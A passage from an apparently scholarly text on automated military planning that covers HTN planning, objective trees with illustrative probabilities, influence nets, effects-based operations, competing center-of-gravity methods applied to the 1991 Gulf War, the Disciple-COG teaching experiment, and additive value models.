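The nearest technique in computer science, hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, dates from the mid-1970s. An HTN planner starts with tasks to perform instead of a goal condition to reach. Some tasks are primitive: a unit can carry them out directly, like the actions in PDDL. The others are compound, and a method describes one way to break a compound task into smaller ones. The planner applies methods until only primitive tasks remain and checks that each can run in the state the earlier ones produce. If one can't, the planner backs up and tries another method.

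A method for the second branch of the tree could look like this:

```
(:method cut-by-air
  :parameters (?a - army ?b - bridge ?s - squadron)
  :task (cut-supplies ?a)
  :precondition (and (supply-road ?a ?b) (in-range ?s ?b))
  :ordered-subtasks (and (suppress-defenses ?s ?b) (bomb ?s ?b)))
```

To cut an army's supplies, the planner finds a bridge on the army's supply road and a squadron within range. It then schedules an attack on the bridge's defenses and then on the bridge itself. If no squadron was in range, the planner would turn to a second method, which might use special forces.

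Methods let a planner use what officers already know about how to do things, which saves a great deal of search. But an ordinary HTN planner can produce only the plans its methods allow, so it will never propose deceiving the enemy if nobody has written a method for it.

The planner also marks the supplies as cut as soon as its plan includes both attacks. If the army has four bridges behind it, the plan calls for bombing one and leaves three standing. An encoder can add a goal condition that no supply road remains open, and the planner will then keep adding attacks until the condition holds in its model. The staff still needs an indicator at each node, as it does at the top of the tree, to know whether supplies have really stopped.

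### Whether the children achieve the parent

Every tree of this kind assumes that achieving the children achieves the parent. For the withdrawal, with *c*₁ to *c*₄ as the four conditions and *A* as the aim, the assumption is

*c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ ∧ *c*₃ ∧ *c*₄ ∧ *D* → *A*

*D* contains everything else that has to be true, including the staff's theory about how a cut-off army behaves. Software engineers face the same problem when they break down a system's goals. In KAOS, a method that Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the subgoals and stated assumptions must together guarantee the parent goal without contradicting each other. Engineers using KAOS have to write *D* down, while military planners usually leave it out of their trees.

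In war, nobody can guarantee the parent, so the staff needs probabilities. Suppose each of the four conditions has a 0.8 chance of holding and that they are independent. (All figures here are invented.) The chance that all four hold is

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Suppose also that the Iraqi army leaves with probability 0.6 if all four hold. The plan then succeeds with probability 0.41 × 0.6, or about 0.25. A commander told that each branch is 80 percent likely to work might not expect the whole plan to fail three times out of four.

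This 0.25 counts only the cases in which the plan works as designed. Iraq might also leave for other reasons, such as a deal brokered by Moscow. If it leaves with probability 0.3 when at least one condition fails, the total chance of withdrawal is 0.25 + 0.59 × 0.3, or about 0.42. The tree's contribution is only the difference between this total and the chance of withdrawal without the plan.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the four conditions share causes. Bad weather grounds the aircraft on which the first three depend. Suppose the weather is good with probability 0.75, and that each condition holds with probability 0.9 in good weather and 0.5 in bad. Each still holds 0.8 of the time overall, but all four now hold together with probability

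0.75 × 0.9⁴ + 0.25 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.51

Conditions can also compete. If every squadron hunting missile launchers is a squadron missing from the attack on the bridges, success on one branch makes failure on another more likely. The possible range is wide:

| How the four conditions are related | All four hold | The plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one fails at a time | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Independent | 0.41 | 0.25 |
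| Share the weather | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| All hold or all fail together | 0.80 | 0.48 |

The staff's estimate for each branch is 0.8 in every row, yet the plan is four times as likely to succeed in the last row as in the first. Shared causes raise the chance of success here because the plan needs all four conditions, but they lower it when the branches are alternatives. Suppose there are two ways to cut the supplies, either would be enough, and each works with probability 0.8. The probability that at least one works is 0.96 if they are independent, but only 0.8 if they succeed and fail together. A backup therefore adds little if it depends on the same weather as the main effort.

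The arithmetic also shows where more work would help most. If the conditions are independent, raising the probability of one from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the plan's chance of success by about 0.03, while raising that of the final link from 0.6 to 0.7 increases it by about 0.04. But a staff has many people working on bridges and radars, and perhaps nobody studying whether a hungry army goes home. An article in War on the Rocks argues that the social sciences offer many techniques for developing and testing such causal theories, even before a government carries out its strategy, but concedes that the ability to do so is "highly imperfect."

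### INSPECT and influence nets

In the mid-1990s, Andre Valente, Yolanda Gil and William Swartout of the University of Southern California built INSPECT, a program that checked human-written air campaign plans for common flaws, including missing parts, faulty structure and a lack of the resources an objective would require. It worked on hierarchies of objectives in the style of strategies-to-tasks. It could read the objectives only in a structured form that separated, for example, the verb "gain" from its object "air superiority" and from the place where the commander wanted it.

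A critic like this is good at work that tired people do badly, such as noticing that one objective out of 80 has no tasks beneath it. It can't judge whether achieving the objectives would make Iraq leave. A plan could give every objective tasks, aircraft and a sensible place in the hierarchy, and so pass a structural check, even if its theory of why Iraq would leave was false.

Influence nets, which researchers at George Mason University developed in the same decade, deal with that link directly. Each node is a statement that may be true, and each arrow has numbers from −1 to 1 that show how much more or less likely one statement makes another. An expert also gives each statement a baseline probability. A rule called causal strength logic then combines the influences.

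As an illustration, suppose the baseline chance that an Iraqi division abandons its positions is 0.2. Hunger pushes it to leave with strength 0.5, and bombing does so with strength 0.4. The combined push is 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7, which closes 70 percent of the gap between the baseline and certainty:

0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76

If fear of execution for desertion acts in the opposite direction with strength 0.5, the net push falls to 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4, and the probability falls to 0.52.

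With this rule, experts estimate far fewer numbers than they would for a complete table. For a statement with ten possible causes, a complete table needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. An influence net needs a baseline and two strengths per arrow, one for when the cause is present and one for when it is absent, for a total of 21 numbers. Experts can supply these in an afternoon, though the numbers may be wrong. The standard calculation also treats the causes as independent, so it misses factors that affect several of them, such as weather.

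### Effects-based operations and the Mattis memorandum

Effects-based operations was an attempt to make this kind of reasoning a general method for running campaigns. Much of the idea came from airmen such as David Deptula, who had helped plan the 1991 air war. They argued that planners should choose targets for the effect they wanted rather than the damage they could do. A command center that its operators have abandoned is as useless to the enemy as one in ruins, and it takes the attacker fewer bombs.

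US Joint Forces Command, which ran joint training and experiments, extended the idea from air defenses to entire societies. Its analysts described an adversary as a system of political, military, economic, social, infrastructure and information nodes, and looked for actions whose effects would spread through the links between them. *JP 3-0* also added effects and a "systems perspective" to joint doctrine.

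In August 2008 General Mattis, who had taken over the command, ordered it to stop using and promoting effects-based operations. In his memorandum, he argued that the approach assumed an unachievable level of predictability, required unobtainable knowledge of the enemy, couldn't anticipate how leaders and societies would react, and neglected passion, imagination and willpower. Within a headquarters, he thought it encouraged micromanagement, put the staff in charge instead of the commander, and buried clear orders under confusing terms. He cited Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon as a warning, after which several assessments had blamed the army's poor performance partly on effects-based ideas.

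Two Air Force officers, P. Mason Carpenter and William Andrews, replied in *Joint Force Quarterly* that the approach had worked in combat, including in Desert Storm, and that Joint Forces Command's additions to it had caused the problems. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, agreed with Mattis and saw nothing in the approach worth saving.

Mattis had already conceded part of the airmen's case by accepting in his memorandum that effects-based methods were useful against "closed systems" whose effects planners can measure. The withdrawal tree contains both closed and open systems. Engineers can predict fairly well what happens to an air defense network when it loses its control centers, but nobody can predict as confidently what a frightened army or its president will do. The 0.6 at the top of the tree is a prediction of the second kind.

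His objection is strong against a staff that treats the 0.6 as a 1. It is weaker as a reason to stop thinking about effects, because planners who never mention effects still assume their tasks will have some. The approach also continued after the memorandum. Five years later, Thompson proposed software that linked the same six kinds of node to show how an attack on one would affect the others.

### Signs of a faulty tree

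Some of the ways in which a tree can fail are visible to a program, while others need a person:

| Failure | Example | Sign | Can a program find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan task | Bombing a factory because aircraft are free that day | No path leads from the task up to an aim | Yes |
| Objective that restates its task | "Bridges destroyed" above "bomb the bridges" | Carrying out the task makes the objective true by definition | Sometimes, from the wording |
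| Lines of effort that undo each other | Cutting the roads by which the enemy should leave | One line removes a fact that another line needs | Yes, if its model includes the fact |
| All boxes green, aim unmet | All four conditions hold and the Iraqis stay | Good reports on every branch, with no change at the top | Only if it tests the aim separately |

Staffs may hide a task that serves no objective by inventing an objective for it. Kent's way of arguing, in which each system serves a task and each task an objective, makes this easy because a clever officer can connect almost anything to winning the Cold War. A better test is to delete the task and estimate how much the chance of achieving the aim falls. If it doesn't fall, the task doesn't belong in the plan.

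An objective that restates its task removes a level at which the plan could turn out to be wrong. If the task is to destroy bridges and the objective is "the army runs short of supplies," the staff may find the army still supplied after every bridge is down, and learn that the plan was wrong. They couldn't learn this from the objective "bridges destroyed," because completing the task always meets it.

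The withdrawal tree itself contains lines of effort that undo each other. Its second branch cuts the bridges behind the Iraqi army to starve it, but under the theory at the top, that army takes its tanks and trucks home over the same bridges. A program would detect the conflict if someone had entered an open road north as a precondition for leaving. People reading the branches one at a time could easily miss it, particularly if different teams had written them.

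When every box is green and the aim remains unmet, the likeliest culprit is the theory at the top. Suppose the staff gives its theory a 0.6 chance of being right. If it is right, the army leaves in any given week with probability 0.5 once all four conditions hold, and if it is wrong, the army never leaves. After two weeks without a withdrawal, the chance that the theory is right has fallen to

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4) ≈ 0.27

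After five weeks it is about 0.04. A planner that tracked only the four branches would still report success and schedule more attacks on bridges. The coalition of 1991 prepared a ground attack while the bombing continued, so it did not depend entirely on such a theory. It launched the attack in the sixth week, with the Iraqi army still in Kuwait.

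## Identifying the center of gravity

Even with a sound tree of objectives, a staff has more targets than it can attack at once. Under military doctrine, the staff should identify the enemy's center of gravity (the source of its strength, freedom of action or will to fight) and concentrate on that. This advice assumes that a center of gravity exists and that trained officers will agree on what it is. A program could follow the advice only if it had a rule for identifying the center of gravity from a description of the enemy. Theorists have proposed several such rules, which often give different results.

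### Clausewitz's metaphor

Clausewitz took the idea from physics. An object balances at its center of gravity, so a blow there can knock it over. Fowler (2002), in *Center of Gravity*, connects this with Clausewitz's comparison of war to a wrestling match, in which each fighter looks for the point where he can topple the other.

Clausewitz gave no technical definition of the center of gravity. In one part of *On War*, he places it where the enemy's forces are most concentrated. In another, he gives a wider range of examples. For Alexander the Great and Frederick the Great it was the army, and in a state torn by factions it is usually the capital. For a small state that relies on a stronger one, it is the protector's army. In an alliance it is the common interest, and in a popular uprising it is the leaders and public opinion.

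Most English-speaking officers know the center of gravity from Michael Howard and Peter Paret's translation of Clausewitz, as "the hub of all power and movement, on which everything depends." In 2003, Echevarria went back to the German in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity* and found that Clausewitz never called the center a source of strength. Echevarria reads it as a focal point that holds an enemy's forces together and gives them direction.

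His best evidence is Clausewitz's account of February 1814, when Napoleon faced a Prussian army under Blücher and a larger Austrian one under Schwarzenberg. Napoleon beat each in turn without destroying either, and a month later they defeated him. Clausewitz thought Napoleon should have kept attacking Blücher, whose enterprising spirit led the others to follow, and that the Austrians would have withdrawn too if Blücher had been beaten. A program that looked for the largest concentration of troops would have picked Schwarzenberg's army instead.

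American doctrine leaves out two restrictions that Echevarria draws from the text. The first is that the parts of the enemy have to be connected closely enough for a blow in one place to affect the rest. Defeating al-Qaeda in Afghanistan might not cause its cells in Singapore to collapse, and Germany in the First World War had to look for two centers, one Anglo-French and one Russian. Echevarria also thinks the concept applies only to wars that aim to defeat the enemy completely. A program built on his reading would sometimes have to report that there is no center of gravity.

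Other readers of Clausewitz disagree. In *The Center of Gravity Concept* (2013), a study from the US Army's staff college, Potter argues that Clausewitz used the idea in limited wars as well as unlimited ones. She attributes the shift from "focal point" to "source of strength" to translation, a preference for simple analysis, and changes in how Americans fight. In *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy* (2012), Echevarria conceded that decades of debate had produced no consensus on the theory's basic nature.

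### From metaphor to method

The US armed services each adapted the concept to their own way of fighting. The Marines, a small force that prefers to strike at weaknesses, first equated centers of gravity with key vulnerabilities. The Army looked for a single source of strength. The Navy insisted in its manual that there can be only one center and gave a long supply line as an example, though Fowler considers such a line a vulnerability of the force it supplies. The term entered joint doctrine in 1993. Every service has to approve joint doctrine, and according to Fowler this waters down the definitions until all of them can accept the wording.

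The Air Force tended to see many centers, each a target for bombers. Colonel John Warden, whose Pentagon staff drafted an early plan for the air war against Iraq, depicted the enemy as five concentric rings. Leadership is in the middle, surrounded by essentials such as electricity and oil, then infrastructure, then the population, and finally the armed forces. Each ring has centers of its own. The scheme's main attraction is that aircraft can attack the inner rings without first defeating the army. Warden's ideas strongly influenced the Air Force officers who planned later strikes in the Balkans, according to the introduction to Davis's *The USAF in the Persian Gulf War*. But the scheme produces a long list of targets and no way to choose among them. Echevarria thinks Warden found so many centers that he reduced the concept to absurdity.

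Joe Strange, who taught at the Marine Corps War College, separated the center from the things around it. His scheme has four parts, which Samal (2026), in *Centre of Gravity Analysis*, illustrates with Strange's own example, the Battle of the Atlantic:

| Part | Meaning | Germany in the Atlantic |
|---|---|---|
| Center of gravity | What resists or threatens you | The U-boat fleet |
| Critical capability | What it can do that you fear | Sink merchant ships faster than the Allies can replace them |
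| Critical requirement | What it needs in order to do that | Enough boats at sea, secure radio, supply submarines |
| Critical vulnerability | A requirement open to attack | Radio messages the Allies could decipher, poorly protected supply submarines |

The Allies broke the codes, hunted the supply submarines and sent long-range aircraft over the part of the ocean where U-boats had operated freely. Strange's scheme is useful because it leads from the center of gravity to things a force can attack. It is less helpful for choosing the center, and Samal notes that different teams may choose different ones.

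Dale Eikmeier, a retired Army colonel, proposed a test for identifying the center of gravity using ends, ways and means. An analyst writes down the enemy's objective (the end) and the action that would achieve it (the way), which is the critical capability. The analyst then asks whether each of the enemy's means *does* that action or is *used* by something else to do it. The doer is the center of gravity, and the things it uses are requirements. On a railroad that has to move freight, the locomotive is the center of gravity because it does the moving, while track, fuel and signals are requirements. *Can Clausewitz's “Center of Gravity” Survive the Digital Age?* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Eikmeier's 2016 definition of a center of gravity as "the primary entity that inherently possesses the critical capabilities to achieve the objective."

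Eikmeier's test is easy to teach and comes closest to something a program could run, but a planner doesn't need its distinction between what acts and what is used. In the PDDL example that sends unit Alpha to a bridge, Alpha does the moving and uses the road. The planner treats "Alpha is at the base" and "a road leads to the bridge" as two preconditions of the same action. If either is false, Alpha doesn't reach the bridge, so an opponent who wants to stop Alpha should attack whichever is easier.

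### Two methods applied to Iraq

Samal, an Indian colonel, applies both Strange's scheme and Eikmeier's test to Iraq in 1991. Using Strange's scheme, he identifies the Republican Guard as the center of gravity because it was Iraq's operational reserve and its most capable force. It could counterattack quickly and strike the coalition's reserves and supply bases. Its vulnerabilities included command centralized in Baghdad, few bridges, supply sites close to the front and poor equipment for fighting at night.

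To apply Eikmeier's test, Samal takes Iraq's objective to be holding Kuwait and the critical capability to be blocking the coalition's offensive. He rules out the political leadership because it sets strategy and uses the armed forces to fight. He also rules out air defenses, supplies and roads because the fighting forces use them. The Republican Guard does the fighting, so it is again the center of gravity, with much the same vulnerabilities as before.

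The two methods therefore agree, but this is weak evidence that either works. One analyst applied both, 35 years after a war about which other analysts had already published their answers. He also gave them the same level of war to look at. With Eikmeier's test in particular, the answer depends on what the analyst writes down for the objective and the action. Only the first row below is Samal's. The others are equally possible accounts of what Iraq was trying to do:

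| Iraq's objective | Action that would achieve it | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Kuwait by force | Block the coalition's offensive | The Republican Guard |
| Hold Kuwait by splitting the coalition | Provoke Israel into joining the war | The missile units |
| Hold Kuwait by outlasting the coalition | Refuse to withdraw | Saddam Hussein |
| Keep Saddam in power | Put down a revolt | The Guard and the security services |

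The people who fought the war didn't agree with one another either. Time's *Desert Storm Revisited* quotes Schwarzkopf describing a single center of gravity for Saddam, his ability to wage war, and then listing Saddam himself, the Republican Guard, and Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. According to Echevarria, Schwarzkopf's air commander had twelve sets of targets, from the national leadership to railroads and ports, and counted each as a center. In the first week of the war, the Los Angeles Times' *Allied Forces Will Target Iraq's ‘Center of Gravity’* (1991) inferred from the bombing of the Guard that planners had chosen it as the center. The Marine Corps Association's *The Gulf War, Maneuver Warfare, and the Operational Art* names Baghdad, the nerve network of Iraq's political and military organization. Samal also tries a method by Milan Vego of the US Naval War College,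 which looks for a center at each level of war.

| Source | Iraq's center of gravity |
|---|---|
| Samal, using Strange or Eikmeier | The Republican Guard |
| Samal, using Vego | The regime (strategic), the Guard (operational), mechanized divisions at the front (tactical) |
| Schwarzkopf | Saddam, the Guard, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons |
| The air commander | Twelve sets of targets |
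| Marine Corps Association | Baghdad |
| Echevarria | None, because the war was limited |

The Guard appears most often, but the outcome of the war doesn't confirm that it was the center. Iraq left Kuwait even though much of the Guard escaped, so destroying it can't have been necessary for the withdrawal, though it might have affected the stability of the Gulf.

Echevarria argues that the coalition would have done as well without the concept. An officer who led part of the planning later said that the headquarters staff had focused more on identifying the center of gravity than on what to do about it. Echevarria thinks the staff could have gone directly from the war's objectives to a list of the capabilities it had to defeat. The 1991 directive supports him, since calling the Republican Guard and Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities centers of gravity added nothing to its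 third paragraph, which already ordered their destruction.

### Whether to keep the concept

Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, would go further and ban the term. In *Stop Looking for the Center of Gravity* (2014), he argues that countries and armies don't have centers of gravity. The metaphor suggests a core whose removal makes everything else collapse, but social organizations adapt. Removing a hostile regime may produce a new one that is just as unfriendly and harder to manage. He also objects that the concept makes defeating the enemy's forces the main task, when a limited campaign may only need to deter them, protect civilians or strengthen a negotiating position.

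His last objection is that he had seen no evidence that decades of work on the concept had improved any military operation. When he tried to write one definition that covered every version he had read, it had to allow for one target or several, for strengths or vulnerabilities, and for effects that were only possibly decisive, so it ruled out almost nothing. He suspects that some planners start with whatever they can attack most effectively and then call it the center.

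Freedman would have planners ask "What is the position you wish to reach?" instead of looking for a center of gravity. The position could be a place, a bargaining advantage or a stake in a struggle for power. His question suits a machine planner better because the answer is a goal, which a planner needs, whereas a center of gravity is a guess about how to reach one. But the answer doesn't tell planners what to attack, and a staff that can't search through thousands of plans still has to narrow its choices.

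Mitchell blames technology for the difficulty of identifying a center of gravity. In Napoleon's time, weapons had so short a range that generals had to gather their troops before a battle, and anyone could see which army mattered most. Modern forces also fight in the air, in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum, and they have layers of backup systems. He writes that planners struggle to identify a center, fail to agree, settle on one and then ignore it in their plans. He suggests keeping Strange's capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities but dropping the center, and repeating the analysis for every domain at every level. The six domains and four levels he names would require 24 analyses, each producing a list of vulnerabilities, and the staff would still have to decide which ones to attack first.

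The strongest reason for keeping the center of gravity concept comes from Huba Wass de Czege, a retired Army general quoted by Echevarria. He found that looking for a center quickly shows planners which vulnerabilities are interesting but lead nowhere useful. Fowler blames the confusion about the concept on doctrine, which in 2002 still had no method for determining a center. He thought the concept would be worth having if it had a clear definition and a general method. *The Primacy of COG Planning* (Kornatz, 2016) also defends the concept, against critics who call Clausewitz's theory too complex for planners. *Strategy*, a reply to Freedman in War on the Rocks, is by an avowed Clausewitzian who finds the concept troublesome but wants to renew it. Echevarria would keep it for wars to the finish, such as the one against al-Qaeda, but would rather see the armed forces abandon it than apply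 it everywhere.

The defenders show that a staff has to set priorities, but not that most enemies have one element that deserves priority over all the others.

### Disciple-COG

When Fowler wrote, a program that followed such a method was already in use at the Army War College. Gheorghe Tecuci and his colleagues at George Mason University built it between 2000 and 2003 with money from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. They were mainly interested in artificial intelligence. Programs that reason from expert knowledge usually depend on a knowledge engineer, a specialist who interviews experts and encodes what they know. Tecuci wanted experts to teach the program directly. Center of gravity analysis was a hard test because it draws on military, political, economic and historical knowledge that textbooks don't fully cover.

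The project's final report, *Collaborative Assistant for Rapid Knowledge Formation and Reasoning* (Tecuci, 2004), describes a two-phase method based on Strange's work and a study from the War College. In the identification phase, the program goes through a country's elements of power, such as its government, military, people and economy, and lists each possible source of strength as a candidate. A strong leader, for example, is a candidate from the government.

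In the testing phase, the program checks each candidate for the critical capabilities that a center of that kind should have. A leader has to

- be protected
- stay informed
- communicate with the government, the military and the people
- have influence over all three
- have their support
- be a driving force
- be irreplaceable

For each capability, the program identifies what it requires and checks whether any of those requirements is vulnerable. It eliminates any candidate that lacks a capability. Several candidates may remain, and the method doesn't rank them. Fowler, who also wrote a conference paper with Tecuci's team, expected the program to cut the list to two or three, from which officers would choose using experience and intuition.

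An officer taught the program by working through a case with it. If the task is to test whether Saddam Hussein is protected, the officer types a question in ordinary English ("What protects him?"), the answer ("His bodyguards") and the smaller task that follows, which is to test whether the bodyguards have a significant vulnerability. The program suggests reasons why this step is correct, such as that the bodyguards protect Saddam, and the officer picks the right ones. From this one example, the program forms a general rule: to test whether a leader is protected, find the protector and look for its vulnerabilities.

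One example doesn't establish how general the rule should be, so the program stores two versions of the rule's conditions. The narrow version covers only people and protectors much like those in the example, while the broad one might cover any person or group with any protector. When the program later applies the rule to a new case, the officer accepts or rejects the result. The program then expands the narrow version to include an accepted case or shrinks the broad version to exclude a rejected one. A knowledge engineer still has to build the underlying vocabulary of objects and relations, and Tecuci reports that experts found it hard to put their reasoning into this form even with help.

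The War College used the program in two courses from 2001. In a course on case studies in center of gravity analysis, each student described a war to a version shaped by the instructor's expertise, which then helped with the analysis. In the other course, on military applications of artificial intelligence, students taught their own copies to identify candidates in 2001 and to eliminate some of them in 2002, and in 2003 they added tests for capabilities, requirements and vulnerabilities. Of the 38 officers who took that course, 30 agreed or strongly agreed that an expert could build such a program with limited help, seven were neutral and one disagreed. Tecuci, Boicu and colleagues (2002), in *Development and Deployment of a Disciple Agent for Center of Gravity Analysis*, presented the system as an application in regular use.

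### The 2003 experiment

In spring 2003, the team tested whether several groups of experts could teach the program in parallel. The program could already identify leaders as candidate centers of gravity but had no rules for testing them. All 13 experts first worked out together how to test whether Saddam was Iraq's center of gravity, which expanded the program's vocabulary. They then split into five teams of two or three, and each team taught its own copy of the program to test leaders for one or two of the capabilities, using the leaders in the 2003 Iraq war, the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and the war on terror. One team, for instance, taught its copy to test whether a leader stays informed and is irreplaceable. A knowledge engineer then merged the five copies.

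| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 432 concepts and features, 29 tasks and 18 rules |
| Joint analysis of Saddam | 37 more concepts and features |
| Teaching, average per team | 5 hours 28 minutes, at 3.53 rules an hour |
| Learned by all five teams | 10 features, 102 tasks and 99 rules |
| Changes during the merger | 4 rules deleted and 12 refined; 83 left as they were |
| Test on North Korea in 2003 | 98.15 percent of reasoning steps judged correct |

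Teams of experts with no experience in knowledge engineering produced their rules in under six hours of teaching on average. Most of the rules survived the merger unchanged, and the merged program could apply them to a country that none of the teams had used in training.

In the North Korean test, each team judged the program's reasoning step by step, but only for the capabilities that team had taught. The 98.15 percent therefore measures how often the program reasoned about a new leader in a way its own teachers accepted. A team that had taught a bad rule would probably have approved of reasoning that followed it. The test was also fairly close to the training, since the experts had started with one dictator, Saddam, and were now judging the program's analysis of another, Kim Jong Il.

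High accuracy on steps also doesn't guarantee high accuracy on conclusions. Suppose that errors are independent and that a conclusion depends on 37 steps, an invented number. The chance that all of them are correct is

0.9815³⁷ ≈ 0.50

If any wrong step spoils the conclusion, the program would reach it by sound reasoning only half the time. Some errors would not spoil it, so the real figure could be higher.

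Even if every step had been correct, the program would have shown only that Kim had the capabilities on the list. The experiment covered only leaders, so the program couldn't compare him with the North Korean army. The teams also had no independently established answer for North Korea to check a conclusion against. Tecuci doesn't claim otherwise, and the project aimed to capture expertise. But a staff that read "98 percent correct" on a briefing slide might well think the program finds the right center of gravity 98 times out of 100.

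### Whether there is a right answer

If officers working separately usually named the same center of gravity, their answer would at least give a program a target. The quarrel over Iraq and Mitchell's account of planners who can't reach a consensus suggest that they don't, but this evidence is mostly anecdotal. A war college could easily run an experiment by giving 20 staffs the same invented war, keeping them apart and counting how many pairs named the same center. With five plausible candidates, staffs that chose at random would agree a fifth of the time, so only agreement well above that would show that the training works. Tecuci's five teams could have run a smaller version by each writing its own analysis of North Korea before seeing the program's.

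Officers who went to the same schools can agree on a center of gravity and still be wrong. Testing their choice would require comparing what happens if the enemy loses it with what happens if the enemy loses something else, and a war can't be rerun to make that comparison. In 1991 the coalition attacked the Republican Guard, the bridges and the command centers in Baghdad within weeks of each other, so Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait doesn't show which of these targets, if any, was decisive.

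A planner with a model of the enemy can make the comparison inside the model. Define the importance of *x* as

*I*(*x*) = *P*(enemy achieves its objective) − *P*(enemy achieves its objective after losing *x*)

and let the enemy adapt to the loss before calculating the second probability. The following figures are invented:

| What Iraq loses | Chance that Iraq still holds Kuwait | Chance that Saddam stays in power |
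|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| The Republican Guard | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The supply roads to Kuwait | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Saddam's links to his commanders | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The supply roads matter most for Kuwait, with an importance of 0.40 against 0.15 for the Guard, but the Guard matters most for Saddam's survival, with 0.45. Eikmeier's test would exclude the roads because an army uses them. If every candidate had about the same importance, the enemy would have no center of gravity, which Echevarria thinks is often the case. The ranking applies only to the model, and a staff that doubts the 0.20 has no reason to trust it.

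A planner that can calculate these numbers doesn't need to identify a center of gravity, because it can compare whole plans directly, including the resources each attack would consume and how attacks combine. The concept might still help it decide which plans to examine first, or help a staff explain the chosen plan to a commander.

Network analysis is a substitute that needs less information. The analyst draws the enemy as a set of points joined by links and looks for points whose removal breaks the network apart, which is close to Echevarria's idea of something that holds the parts together. Suppose a headquarters has a radio link to each of six divisions, and the divisions have no links to one another. All 21 pairs of points can exchange messages, either directly or through the headquarters. If an attack destroys one division, the 15 pairs that remain can still communicate, but if it destroys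 the headquarters, none of the remaining pairs can.

If each division also has links to two neighbors, so that the six form a ring, destroying the headquarters leaves all 15 pairs of divisions in contact, and the network no longer has a center in this sense. The enemy could make this change by laying six telephone lines after the first attack, which is a small example of Freedman's point about adaptation. The method also depends on knowing the links and what they carry. Blücher's importance to the alliance of 1814 came from his aggressiveness, which wouldn't appear on a diagram of who could send messages to whom.

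Language models can produce a center of gravity analysis in seconds, using Strange's categories or Eikmeier's, but most tests of them on military planning have covered other tasks. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, found that their application could generate effective plans for some scenarios but also misinterpreted data and gave inconsistent outputs. A staff could easily measure inconsistency in center of gravity analysis by asking a model the same question 20 times with slight changes in wording and counting the different answers.

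The 1991 war would be a poor test case, because a model was probably trained on many articles that name the Republican Guard as Iraq's center of gravity. It could give that answer every time without analyzing Iraq. An invented war would avoid this problem, but someone would still have to decide which answer to mark as correct.

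## Weighing the ends with value models

A planner that compares whole campaigns, instead of looking for one decisive target, needs a measure of how good each outcome would be. The purposes of the 1991 directive can conflict. Going on to destroy the Republican Guard might have made the Gulf more secure, but it would have put more American lives at risk. The directive doesn't state how much of one purpose Bush would give up for another, and leaders often have reasons to avoid ranking their aims. Decision analysts, who advise on choices with several conflicting objectives, have a standard way of asking people about such trade-offs and turning the answers into a formula.

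### Values before options

Ralph Keeney, an American decision analyst, thinks most people decide backward, by listing their options and only then asking what they want. In *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he argues for stating values first. He defines values as "principles for evaluating the desirability of any possible alternatives or consequences." Options matter only as means to achieve them. Keeney allows some back and forth between values and options, but he puts values first, as officers ask, and a machine planner needs the same order.

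Value-focused thinking separates fundamental objectives, which people care about for their own sake, from means objectives, which matter only for what they lead to. JPT's *Asset Management*, an article for petroleum engineers, gives the example of reducing operating accidents on a pipeline. This is a means objective, because accidents matter for the deaths, pollution and repair costs they cause. Only the fundamental objectives belong in the evaluation, because a model that scored both accidents and deaths would count the same harm twice.

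An encoder could easily make this mistake with the 1991 directive by giving points for a secure Gulf and additional points for destroying the Republican Guard. The planner would then accept more casualties to destroy the Guard than the government would, and would keep attacking it even when doing so did not improve security. According to a summary of Keeney's book *Value-Focused Thinking*, an end in one decision is a means in another, so an encoder who collects objectives from several levels of command has to check which of them are means to others on the list.

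### The additive value model

The usual formula adds up how well an option does on each objective. For an option with results *x*₁ to *x*ₙ on *n* objectives, its value is

*v*(*x*) = *w*₁*v*₁(*x*₁) + *w*₂*v*₂(*x*₂) + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Each *v*ᵢ converts a result, such as a number of days, to a scale from 0 for the worst result considered to 1 for the best. The weights *w*ᵢ are positive and sum to 1. The *v*ᵢ and the weights convert days and casualties into value, so this equation, unlike Lykke's, adds quantities with a common unit.

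The formula can represent someone's preferences only if the objectives are mutually preferentially independent. Take any group of the objectives and hold the rest at some fixed level *z*. If the person prefers results *a* to results *b* on that group, the same must be true for every other level of *z*:

(*a*, *z*) ≽ (*b*, *z*) for one *z* implies (*a*, *z*′) ≽ (*b*, *z*′) for every *z*′

Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, restate the classic result that with three or more objectives, an additive value function exists if and only if the objectives are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that preferences over any subset of them don't depend on the fixed levels of the rest. With only two objectives, this condition is too weak, and analysts also need steps of equal value on one objective to stay equal, in effect, whatever the level of the other.

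The directive's purposes fail the test. While Iraqi troops occupied Kuwait, a restored government would have controlled almost nothing, and Bush would hardly have risked many lives to restore it. Once the troops had left, he might have risked far more. The number of lives he would risk to restore Kuwait's government therefore depends on a third objective, the withdrawal of Iraqi troops. An encoder can fix this by merging the withdrawal and the restoration into one objective, such as "Kuwait's own government controls Kuwait," with a scale from full occupation to full control.

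Smith and Dyer's article is written as an argument between the two of them about what else analysts assume. In practice, an analyst draws each curve *v*ᵢ separately by asking which result lies halfway in value between the worst and the best. A person can answer only if the size of an improvement means something on its own and doesn't depend on the other objectives. Many applications rely on this assumption without stating it.

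They show the danger with a patient who values life as quality times the square root of its length in years (the full example also includes income). This patient's preferences pass the independence test. When asked for the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and one of 1, the patient naturally says 0.6. The correct midpoint for an additive model is about 0.45, because the patient would give up as many years to go from 0.2 to 0.45 as to go from 0.45 to 1.

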